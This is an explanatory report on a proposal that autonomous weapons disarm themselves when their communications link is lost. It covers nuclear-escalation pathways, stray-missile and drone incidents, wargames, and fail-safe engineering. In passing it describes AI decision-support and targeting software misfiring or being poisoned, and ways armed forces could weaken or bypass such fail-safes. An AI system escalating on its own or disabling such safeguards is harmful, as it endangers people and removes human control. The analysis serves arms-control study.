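# Disabling autonomous weapons when communications are lost, and the risk of nuclear escalation

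## What is the proposal, and what does it assume?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its owners may still want to watch it and call it off, which requires a working communications connection. In November 2024, the analysts Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang argued that the weapon should switch itself off if that connection fails, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. They made the proposal in *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, published by the Arms Control Association, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

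Klare and Liang want the international community to adopt binding rules that require humans to oversee autonomous weapons at all times. Any such weapon that lost radio contact with its human controllers would have to deactivate automatically. They expect these rules to lower the risk that faulty AI causes a weapon to accidentally strike an adversary's nuclear command systems or retaliatory forces.

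That expectation takes up one sentence of the brief, and Klare and Liang offer no model or data for it. The closest they come to an argument is an earlier scenario in which one state's autonomous system damages another's nuclear delivery system because of a mechanical failure or a defect in an algorithm. They write that, with forces on high alert, the victim could mistake the accident for a limited escalation at best, and at worst for the start of a large conventional pre-emptive attack. This is a reason to fear faulty strikes, but it doesn't connect them to lost communications, and the proposal depends on that connection.

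Losing communications might matter for two reasons, and Klare and Liang don't choose between them. One is that the person who could have corrected a fault no longer can, so the fail-safe substitutes for the absent supervisor. The other is that a weapon that has stopped communicating has probably broken in other ways too. In that case the fail-safe is a crude fault detector, and its value depends on how often malfunctioning weapons also stop communicating.

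### The terms

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the US armed forces, defines these weapons by who picks the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator picks the target and the machine does much of the rest. The usual example is a "fire-and-forget" missile, which homes in with its own seeker after a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and launches. The operator may also pick a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank.

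An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. For example, a drone might circle over a coast with instructions to attack any air-defence radar it detects, without a person choosing the specific radar. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on navy ships is close to this. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, gives it as an example of a defensive system that can track and engage an incoming missile without a human ordering it to fire, though he treats such systems as precursors of autonomous weapons and not as the main subject of the debate.

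Operators monitor a weapon and send it commands over a communications link, such as the satellite channel that carries a drone's camera picture to its crew and the crew's orders back. The link counts as lost when the weapon has received no valid signal for longer than a set time, called the timeout. A lost-link fail-safe is a device or program that then makes the weapon harmless, for example by making a drone turn for home. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses this return home as a measure for uncrewed aircraft.

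Fail-deadly systems do the opposite and treat silence as a reason to move towards attack. Horowitz and colleagues describe a Soviet system, Perimeter, designed to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the leadership. Once officers had activated it in a crisis, it would use sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check for communications to the General Staff. If no order to halt came within 15 minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was and whether it ever entered service. The design still shows that how a machine responds to a lost link is an engineering choice, which Klare and Liang want a treaty to settle.

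Two kinds of target matter here, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and second-strike forces. NC3 consists of the sensors (such as early-warning radars), command posts and links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Second-strike forces are the nuclear forces that a state expects to survive a first strike and to use in reply, such as submarines that carry ballistic missiles. They are stabilising because an attacker who can't destroy them gains little by attacking first. Attacks on either kind of target are called counterforce.

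Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state commits an escalatory act that it did not intend, because of a malfunction, human error or poor control over its forces. For example, a drone might mistake a nuclear missile launcher for a fuel truck and attack it. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not know that the act will cross an adversary's red line, as when a commander bombs a radar without knowing that it also gives warning of nuclear attack.

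A lost-link fail-safe can change what a drone does, but not what a commander does when the weapon works and the link is up. Even a perfect fail-safe would therefore leave the risk of inadvertent escalation unchanged. There is also little historical evidence about accidental escalation. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents have raised tensions between states many times without leading to escalation. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show how much risk the rule would remove.

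### Earlier and later versions

Klare had worried about autonomous weapons and nuclear forces for some years before the brief, but mostly about the weapons' deliberate use. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) describes self-directed swarms that a state sends out to destroy ships, radars and command centres. The victim might take such an attack for the prelude to a nuclear first strike, especially where nuclear and conventional command systems share a site (analysts call this entanglement). Klare's priorities for binding agreements included measures to prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile missiles and other second-strike forces. Such an agreement would restrain what governments choose to do, but the 2024 rule is aimed at defective machines that act without a government's choosing, a problem that needs a different remedy.

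The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024), sent six months before the brief, called for a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons that operate in combat without continuous human supervision. It also called for all states to keep uninterrupted human control over any autonomous weapon that might take part in strategic counterforce missions. Nuclear-armed states were asked to build automated "tripwires" into their advanced command systems to block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that no human had approved.

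Klare and Liang write in the November brief that many governments and organisations, including the Association, had already submitted proposals "to this end" to the Secretary-General and to a UN expert group. The Association's submission to the Secretary-General includes a proposal for human oversight, but no rule that weapons be automatically inactivated when communications are lost.

The two documents still fit together fairly well. The May document demands uninterrupted control, and the November rule of automatic inactivation is one answer to what a weapon should do when that control is interrupted. However, the May demand covers weapons with a possible counterforce role, while the November rule covers every autonomous weapon, including one on an ordinary conventional mission that strays towards a missile base. The wider coverage is an advantage if the worry is faults, because a faulty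 weapon may attack something that was never part of its mission. It also makes the rule much harder for armed forces to accept.

The submission describes two ways an unauthorised strike could begin, both more specific than anything in the brief. A weapon on an observation mission might attack by accident, or a central decision-support system (software that recommends or assigns military actions) might send an erroneous command to a strike force. A lost-link fail-safe would not respond to the erroneous command, because the communications link would still be working. The submission's demand that states keep counterforce weapons out of decision-support systems would address this case.

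Later statements by the Association leave out the clause on inactivating weapons when communications are lost. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, its executive director, Kimball (2026), repeated the calls for tripwires and for binding rules on human oversight. In a September article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) listed attacks by autonomous weapons on nuclear-related sites among the risks and proposed automated "firebreaks" in command systems. He gave no reason for omitting the clause, so we shouldn't infer that the Association has changed its mind. Binding rules of any kind are still some way off. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on elements of an instrument but did not settle what kind of instrument it would be.

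### What has to be true for the rule to work

The claim that automatic inactivation would reduce unintended strikes on nuclear forces rests on six assumptions, most of which Klare and Liang leave unstated.

A fault has to occur that would otherwise lead to such a strike. Klare and Liang have faulty AI in mind, but the Department of Defense's definition of a "failure" is much wider. It includes human error, coding errors, cyber-attack, decoys, unforeseen battlefield situations, degraded communications, jamming (drowning a signal in noise) and spoofing (replacing it with a false one). Only some of these break the communications link.

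The proposal also assumes that the communications link will be down when the weapon makes a dangerous error, and this assumption needs the most scrutiny. If a weapon's image-recognition software misclassifies a mobile missile launcher while its radio works normally, the fail-safe does not activate, and preventing a mistaken attack depends on the human overseer. The proposal is meant to ensure that either someone is watching and can intervene or the weapon is inactive, but the overseer still has to notice the error and act on it. Horowitz and colleagues cite the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Human operators had the final decision to fire, and they trusted the incorrect signals from their automated radar systems.

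The weapon also has to detect that it has lost the link. This is easy if the radio simply goes dead, but harder if the signal is intermittent, an adversary supplies a false one, or the fault has damaged the part of the weapon that does the checking. Klare and Liang refer only to a device that "loses radio communication", without saying how long the silence must last or what kind of signal would count as contact.

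The weapon must be inactivated before it attacks. If the timeout is ten minutes, a weapon that is two minutes from its target when the link fails will reach it first. Inactivation could mean making the warhead safe, landing, returning to base or self-destructing, and the brief doesn't specify which. These take different lengths of time and fail in different ways. Horowitz and colleagues, writing about uncrewed aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, warn that encrypted links and an automatic return home "cannot always guarantee effective control".

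These conditions multiply. Write F for a fault that would lead to a strike on nuclear forces, L for a lost link at the critical time, D for detection of the loss, and I for inactivation before the attack. The share of such strikes that the fail-safe prevents is then

P(L | F) × P(D | L, F) × P(I | D, L, F),

where each term is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones have happened. Some invented figures show which term matters most. If detection and inactivation each succeed nine times in ten, and the link is down in 5 per cent of faulty attacks, the fail-safe prevents about 4 per cent of them. If the link is down in 80 per cent, because heavy jamming accompanies the fighting or because the same defect disables both the radio and the targeting, it prevents about 65 per cent. Better engineering can push the last two terms towards one. It can't do much about the first, which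 depends on the kind of fault and on the adversary. Nobody has published a value for it in support of the rule.

The proposal also assumes that an inactive weapon does no harm. The brief itself gives a reason to doubt this. Klare and Liang warn that an adversary could mistake reconnaissance drones for strike weapons and feel pressure to escalate even if nothing is hit. From the ground, a weapon that has just disabled itself above a missile field looks much like one about to attack. A disabled weapon may also come down in foreign territory. Horowitz and colleagues note that the Iranian government obtained sensitive technology when a US RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011.

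The other assumption is that states will go on behaving as they did before the rule, but they have reasons to change. Sauer points out that autonomy is appealing partly because it removes the need for a communications link, which an enemy can disrupt or capture, which may give away the weapon's position, and which always adds some delay. A lost-link rule makes the link compulsory again, and an adversary would know that breaking it disarms the weapon. Armed forces might respond by investing in sturdier communications, which would be welcome. They might also set timeouts so long that the rule has little effect, or classify a weapon as semi-autonomous to escape it. The U.S. Department of Defense already defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

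## How could a faulty weapon strike nuclear forces, and why would that escalate?

The rule is worth having only if faulty weapons could plausibly hit nuclear forces and the state they hit might react dangerously. Klare and Liang discuss both points briefly. Other analysts have examined in more detail how a state might react, but mostly to deliberate attacks.

### Routes to an unintended strike

An autonomous weapon searching for trucks that carry conventional missiles could strike nuclear missiles by mistake. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, warn that US forces might make this mistake with Chinese ballistic missiles, several of which come in nuclear and conventional variants that look alike. Better image recognition could help distinguish those variants, but the DF-26, an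 intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either warhead. A weapon's software could identify a DF-26 correctly and still have no way to determine which warhead was on it.

Designers can limit the area where a weapon operates and the types of target it may attack, as Klare (2023) describes in *Assessing the Dangers*. These limits are best at protecting nuclear forces at fixed sites. Mobile launchers survive by moving, so an area that held no nuclear forces when planners drew its boundary may hold some a few hours later.

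Other targets serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. Russian ground-based radars give warning of nuclear attack, but they also track objects in space, and the United States might attack them in a conventional war to protect its satellites. Satellite ground stations and command posts can also serve both purposes, or share a site with something that does. The Carnegie Endowment's 2017 volume *Entanglement* attributes the mixing of Russian nuclear and conventional forces to economic and administrative convenience, and Acton and colleagues expect cost to be a significant barrier to separating them.

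A commander who orders an attack on such a radar risks inadvertent escalation even if the weapon works properly. Autonomy makes the distinction between an ordered attack and a malfunction a little less clear, because a commander might approve a type of target, such as any air-defence radar in a given area, without considering the particular radar the weapon finds.

A surveillance mission can also end in an attack if the drone is armed. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association brief, expect that swarms of reconnaissance drones could help armed forces find mobile launchers. Finding them takes real-time surveillance and knowledge of the crews' routines, so the drones would spend much of their time close to nuclear weapons, where an unwanted attack caused by a defect would do the most harm. A state could prevent such attacks by sending only unarmed drones, although the other side might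 not be able to tell that they were unarmed.

The error may also begin in decision-support software. Staff officers normally check a strike plan for the pressure it would put on an enemy's nuclear forces. Klare and Liang fear that software that is poorly coded or trained on incomplete data would give this concern too little weight and propose a strike on NC3. If the weapon is also autonomous, the escalation risk could go unchecked at both stages. Johnson (2020) goes further in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, arguing that such software is destabilising because it displaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

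Finally, the training data may be corrupt, either by accident or because an enemy has tampered with it (data poisoning). Klare and Liang discuss this mainly for early-warning and planning software, but it could also affect a weapon's target recognition. Unlike most mechanical faults, a software fault affects every weapon running the same program. A government might accept that one stray drone was an accident, but if six drones hit six launchers on the same night, it would probably conclude that the strikes were part of a deliberate campaign.

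Bad data could also mislead the warning software of the country under attack. Real data on nuclear operations is scarce, so developers would have to train this software on simulations. Klare and Liang describe an algorithm, trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, that mistakes a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. They give no example of an autonomous weapon hitting nuclear forces in any of these ways, and nobody knows how often to expect it.

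### How the victim might read the strike

James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) considers a conventional war in which one side attacks equipment that also serves the other's nuclear forces. It describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

One familiar route to escalation is crisis instability, in which a state that fears losing its nuclear forces has a reason to use them, or at least get them ready, before the attack comes. Acton and colleagues think this mainly applies when Russia or China is the victim, because both worry that the United States could disarm them, even with conventional weapons. If US weapons hit an early-warning radar, Russian leaders might expect an attack on their missiles next. They could disperse mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use,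 and Washington could mistake any of these for preparations to strike first. In an extreme case, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but even dispersing its missiles for safety could alarm Washington.

Misinterpreted warning occurs when a state wrongly believes a nuclear attack is on its way because someone has attacked the systems it would use to detect or intercept one. This can happen even if the state doesn't fear for its own forces. Acton (2018) gives an example in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*. In it, US defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, so Russia attacks the early-warning system that supports those defences. American leaders might conclude that Russia wanted to make sure a limited nuclear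 strike on the United States would get through.

The damage-limitation window depends on US strategy. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them, and to intercept others in flight. It would need sophisticated sensors to find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. An adversary that began to destroy those sensors might convince American leaders that they must act now or lose the option. Acton later added a preface clarifying that he thinks such operations would almost certainly fail, but that political leaders may not fully understand this and may be reluctant to give them up.

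In most of Acton's cases, someone ordered the attack and the victim is wrong only about its purpose. After a malfunction, the victim would also have to believe wrongly that someone ordered the attack. That mistake would be easy to make during a war in which hundreds of the attacker's other weapons are working as intended. Acton and colleagues add that Chinese and Russian experts don't generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which makes leaders more inclined to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

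Many of the sensors behind the damage-limitation window are in space or far from any likely battlefield, so a stray drone is unlikely to reach them. But it could well reach a mobile launcher or a radar near the front. Of these mechanisms, crisis instability in Russia or China therefore matters most for the proposed rule.

### A scenario, from fault to nuclear alert

RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, describes a hypothetical war around 2030 in which Russia has invaded the Baltics. To help expel the Russian force, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Laird worries that even if the campaign went to plan, Moscow could see it as an attack on the networks its nuclear forces rely on. If a weapon also malfunctioned,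 events might run as follows.

1. NATO commanders order a swarm to destroy air-defence radars within a fixed area. One drone's recognition software has a defect and classifies a missile early-warning radar as an air-defence radar.
2. The drone destroys the antenna, and Russian officers lose their view of one sector of the sky.
3. These officers have watched NATO weapons destroy radars all night. They have little reason to think that this strike was different.
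4. NATO commanders don't notice anything wrong. Their screens show a destroyed radar, which is what they ordered.
5. Russian leaders fear that a larger attack will follow. They move mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases and put bombers on alert.
6. US satellites detect the movement. American leaders can't tell whether Russia is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them, so they raise their own alert level.

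Both sides now have nuclear forces on alert, although NATO never meant to threaten Russia's. The sequence could still stop, for example if Russia's other radars covered the gap or if NATO discovered the error and admitted it. Laird gives reasons to doubt that an admission would come in time or help much. Fighting at machine speed leaves little time to exchange signals, and autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack. Russian leaders would find an apology hard to believe while the rest of the swarm was still attacking.

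### Stray missiles and damaged radars

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 125 km inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, DW reported in *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). It was unarmed, according to The Vibes' *India sacks officers over accidental missile launch into Pakistan* (2022), though this type of missile can carry a nuclear warhead.

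Two days later India's defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). In August an inquiry blamed three officers for not following procedure, and the government dismissed them. The air force later told a court that the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box. The commander of a road convoy had not made sure that crews disconnected them before moving off, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*.

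Pakistan asked India what safeguards it had against accidental launches. The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times wrote that the two rivals handled the incident calmly because there were no casualties. The BrahMos is not an autonomous weapon, and people caused the accident, so the case is not evidence of how often AI fails. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, did tolerate a stray missile from its main rival, but this was peacetime, and the single missile hit nothing of military value. India's change of explanation is less reassuring, because in a crisis the owner of a faulty weapon may have only minutes to explain what happened, and its first account could be wrong.

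In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in the radar network that warns Russia of nuclear attack (Liang, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, 2024). These attacks were deliberate, but Klare and Liang fear a machine might carry out a similar one by accident. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. At Orsk, some 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory, they showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar.

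Ukrainian sources said the radars monitored Ukrainian operations. Acton calculated that Armavir could detect ballistic missile launches only in a narrow sector of southern Ukraine that included Crimea, and he thought it implausible that Orsk helped Russia in the war at all. The strike on Armavir was also poorly timed. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, noted that Russia had just begun exercises with its tactical nuclear forces.

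Russian doctrine allowed for nuclear use in response to attacks of this type, but Russia showed restraint. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response", and US officials told Ukraine they were concerned. Russia was similarly restrained after Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in June 2025. *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no public indication that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

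Acton (2024) warned against taking much comfort from the lack of escalation after Ukraine's attacks on Russia's warning system, in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons against targets in Russia. The system has some redundancy, so the attacks probably did little to reduce its performance. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed the attacks with a nuclear first strike. The United States could, and Acton worried that Russian leaders might suspect it was involved. In a direct war between the two countries, they would know it was responsible. Acton also asked US officials to imagine how they would react to an attack on an American warning radar. The Trump administration had explicitly threatened that it might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

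Several weapons have gone astray since then, in tenser conditions than in 2022. New Statesman's *Russia's drones are getting closer* (2026) describes a Russian drone that hit a ten-storey apartment block in Galati, Romania, in May 2026 and injured two people. It had probably gone off course during an attack on Ukraine. Romania called the strike a serious escalation, and NATO promised stronger defences. On 20 May, Lithuanian officials rushed their president and prime minister to shelters after reports of an incoming drone. Stray Ukrainian drones had recently set off a series of alerts in the Baltic states, so even a friendly country's malfunctions can send leaders to shelters.

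Poland was less willing to treat a missile crash as an accident. When three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles crashed in the east of the country, Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it a deliberate provocation, timed to coincide with military exercises nearby. The Slovenian news site 24ur reported this in *Ruski dron priletel v poljski zračni prostor, Nato pošilja letalo AWACS*. NATO responded by sending an airborne early-warning aircraft. A few days later, a Russian drone, reportedly on reconnaissance, briefly crossed the border. Polish forces tracked it but didn't shoot it down, because that might have hurt civilians.

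None of these stray weapons hit nuclear forces. Deliberate attacks on such forces may have continued. The August 2026 opinion article *Ukraine and Our Wildly Reckless Flirtation With a Nuclear War* (Bivens, 2026) asserted that Ukraine was still striking Russian nuclear weapons systems. But even a longer record of restraint would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If each incident carries the same independent probability p of nuclear escalation, the probability that n incidents all pass without escalation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five incidents without escalation are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a p as high as 45 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 such incidents. The real p is surely far below 45 per cent, but we can say so almost entirely because of what we know about governments and their interests.

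### RAND's wargame

No war between nuclear powers has involved large numbers of autonomous weapons on both sides, so analysts have used a wargame to explore how one might unfold. RAND, a US research organisation, described its game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts it move by move. The game was set in a future East Asian crisis, with players representing China on one side and the United States and its allies, including Japan, on the other. China left many decisions to AI but had crews aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept humans in charge of decisions and put more uncrewed systems at the front.

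China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The United States and Japan then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, apparently on Laoshi's recommendation, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

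American and Japanese forces went after the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The US players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

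RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on the opacity of China's AI and on how readily players attacked uncrewed machines. Researchers can't tell from one game which of these factors mattered, or whether other players would have avoided the whole sequence. They would have to run the game many times, changing one feature at a time. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models in a US-China crisis game, describes a recent move towards larger datasets for this reason.

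A war game played only once can reveal how players reason, and sometimes it changes minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits the 1983 US game Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The causes of escalation remain hard to isolate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players and acknowledged that they don't know where the escalation comes from.

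RAND's game is limited evidence for the proposed rule because, in the Sasakawa account, no weapon malfunctioned and nobody used nuclear weapons. The players escalated through their own choices while their systems worked. The game supports a general worry about autonomous weapons in a crisis, but it didn't test what happens after a faulty strike on nuclear forces.

### The case for doubting that one strike would matter

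Acton doesn't expect a single strike to start a nuclear war. He called nuclear use a disproportionate, and therefore unlikely, response to the attacks on Russia's radars. In his 2018 work, he thought a victim of such attacks would more probably make threats or disperse its missiles.

A sceptic can add that one drone can't disarm a major nuclear power. A state that loses one launcher still has the others, so it can wait to find out what happened, whereas using nuclear weapons would invite retaliation. Both governments would also have reason to accept that the strike was an accident. Recent wars offer some support for this argument. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms-control negotiator, notes in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases, that Iran and its allies repeatedly attacked Israel, and that India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. Soha's *Chiêu bài răn đe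 hạt nhân vô tác dụng với Ukraine*, a Vietnamese summary of her article, presents these cases as evidence that nuclear threats no longer deter conventional attack. In each case, nuclear-armed states were deliberately attacked, sometimes far more heavily than a stray drone could manage, and did not use nuclear weapons.

This is convincing for an isolated accident in peacetime, but less so for a conventional war between nuclear powers, where the stray strike would come on top of many intended ones and leaders might already fear for their deterrent. Even there, one more strike would probably add only a little to the danger. If each stray strike added a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war, a fail-safe that prevented five of them would remove a risk of about half of one per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a small probability per strike could still justify some effort. Acton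 argues that the consequences of nuclear war are so dire that even a small increase in its likelihood is deeply undesirable. The same reasoning applies to any small risk that the fail-safe itself creates.

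## How does a lost-link fail-safe work?

A lost-link fail-safe depends on a timer in the weapon. The operators' control station sends the weapon a signal at short intervals, perhaps every second, and each valid signal resets the timer to zero. If the timer reaches a preset limit, the timeout, the weapon treats its link as lost and makes itself harmless.

The closest documented equivalent is on missile test ranges, where safety staff need to be able to stop a missile or drone that veers towards a town. They can require its owners to fit a flight termination system, a separate set of receivers, batteries and, often, explosive charges that can end the flight on command. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) gives the US military ranges' common requirements, which the ranges worked on with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. It covers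 an optional fail-safe that ends the flight automatically when the command signal is lost.

### From the last signal to a safe state

The weapon has to check that each signal comes from its controllers, because an adversary could otherwise imitate the signal and keep a stray weapon active. The most common termination systems used to have no encryption. NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* describes a programme to add it, which followed inadvertent terminations of the Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft, and the Strategic Target System, a target missile. The new message format identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and includes a command counter to prevent spoofing. Such counters normally go up with each message, so a receiver can reject a recording of an old one.

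A valid signal shows that the transmitter is working, but not that anyone is supervising the weapon. A control station could keep sending signals automatically after its operators had left the room. Some trains address a similar problem by braking unless the driver presses a pedal or button from time to time. An autonomous weapon could also require its operators to confirm at intervals that they were still watching.

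The link can fail in one direction while still working in the other. If the weapon's camera picture stops reaching the operators but their signals still reach the weapon, the timer will keep resetting even though the operators can't see what the weapon is doing. Designers could prevent this by making the control station stop sending signals whenever it stops receiving data from the weapon.

On test ranges, the length of the timeout depends on the vehicle's performance. If the signal returns before the timeout expires, the timer resets to zero only after the receiver detects at least one valid encrypted command or, in older tone-based systems, 10 milliseconds of continuous signal. This makes a burst of noise less likely to count as contact.

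A broken receiver can look exactly like a lost link. To avoid destroying a healthy vehicle when one receiver fails, engineers can connect two so that a receiver that still detects the signal blocks the other from ending the flight. Suppose each receiver has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a lost link and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real one. If their faults are independent, this arrangement cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 but raises the chance of missing a real loss to about 2 per cent.

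An armed force worried about losing weapons would probably choose this arrangement. A government more worried about nuclear escalation might want either receiver to be able to disarm the warhead alone, which would reverse the two figures. A rule that only required a fail-safe would allow both designs.

Once the weapon determines that the link is lost, it has to disarm its warhead and then fly somewhere, land or destroy itself. Most test ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command to terminate and the start of the physical action. Landing or returning home takes much longer, so the weapon should disarm its warhead before doing either.

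The Arms Control Association brief doesn't specify whether operators may switch a weapon back on when contact returns. Termination on test ranges is irrevocable, but a weapon that has only disarmed itself could resume its mission. If any valid signal rearmed it, a weapon with poor reception might repeatedly disarm and rearm, and might attack a target it had selected while no one was supervising it.

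A safer design would keep the warhead disarmed until the weapon had reported its position, condition and intended target, and an operator had sent a separate command to rearm it. Under a similar U.S. Department of Defense policy, weapons that can't complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

### Why the timer should be separate from the targeting software

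Suppose the same computer recognises targets and counts the seconds since the last signal. If a software fault freezes the computer, the timer may stop too, and the weapon may carry on with its last instruction. A fault could also overwrite the memory that holds the timer. In both cases, the fault that makes the weapon dangerous also disables the fail-safe. The probabilities of detection and inactivation could then be high in ordinary tests but low when such a fault occurs.

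The Range Commanders Council tries to prevent this by requiring a termination system to work even if every other system on the vehicle fails. The termination system has its own power supply, and by default the receiver's signal goes to the devices that arm the charges without passing through the vehicle's guidance computer. Designers of termination software must also plan for hardware faults such as a single corrupted bit, a processor that jumps to the wrong place in memory, or a clock that runs slow. A slow clock would be especially bad for a lost-link timer, because a 60-second timer could take several minutes to run out.

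Separation also makes updates easier. The Council requires independent checks of termination software before approval and again after any modification. During a war, an armed force might want to update its target recognition every few weeks as the enemy changed its camouflage. If the timer were part of the same program, engineers would have to recheck the fail-safe each time, whereas a small separate timer could stay the same for years.

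The warhead interlock keeps the firing circuit from setting off the explosive. The targeting software should not be able to control it, so that no decision about a target can override the fail-safe when the link is lost. In the safest arrangement, the warhead can fire only while the timer supplies a continuous permission signal, so a dead timer, a cut wire or a flat battery would leave the warhead safe. If the timer instead had to send a command to disarm, any of these faults would leave the warhead live.

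Termination systems used on test ranges can include a comparable fail-safe for power failures. It responds to falling voltage, and engineers must set it to act before the parts it depends on stop working.

Separate parts add weight and cost, which matters for a small drone that its owners expect to lose. The Council allows exceptions to its rules on duplicate parts for vehicles with little space, but range safety staff must approve each one.

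Those staff are independent of the people whose missile they may have to destroy. They normally operate the termination controls themselves, and the missile's owners can't activate the system without their approval. In war, the same armed force would own the weapon, set the timeout and maintain the fail-safe. It would have a motive to turn the fail-safe off and might find this easy to do. The Council requires that a range fail-safe can be permanently deactivated with a plug or a jumper (a small removable connector).

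### What each safe state leaves behind

A weapon that poses no threat to its intended target can still cause problems for the country beneath it. The main fail-safe options differ in what they leave behind and whether operators can reverse them.

| Safe state | What remains | Can operators reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead disarmed, flight continues | An aircraft still on course, and later a wreck with its explosive inside | Yes, until it crashes |
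| Loiter | An aircraft circling until it runs out of fuel | Yes, while it is flying |
| Return to base | An aircraft that may cross a border on its way home | Yes, while it is flying |
| Land or sink | A largely intact weapon that someone may capture | Perhaps, if it can take off or surface again |
| Self-destruct | Debris and an explosion | No |

Disarming the warhead is the quickest option and removes most of the danger to a target. A 200 kg drone flying at 50 m/s has about 250 kilojoules of kinetic energy, equal to about 60 grams of TNT. That could damage a radar antenna, but it would do much less damage than a warhead containing tens of kilograms of explosive. A one-tonne cruise missile at 250 m/s has about 125 times as much energy as the drone, mainly because it is faster, so disarming its warhead doesn't make a direct hit harmless.

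Loitering gives the link time to recover. It is sensible over open sea but a bad idea over a missile base, where the crews below couldn't tell that the warhead was safe. Designers also have to choose what happens when the weapon's fuel runs low.

Returning to base saves the weapon and keeps its technology out of enemy hands. But a drone deep inside another country has to cross more of that country to get home, perhaps past air defences that are already on alert, and it may also cross a neutral state. If someone is spoofing its satellite navigation, it may not get home.

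A weapon that lands soon after losing its link spends less time in the air, but the other side may recover it. The other side may also recover an underwater weapon that sinks in shallow water. The risk of capture gives armed forces a reason to prefer self-destruction, particularly for their most advanced weapons.

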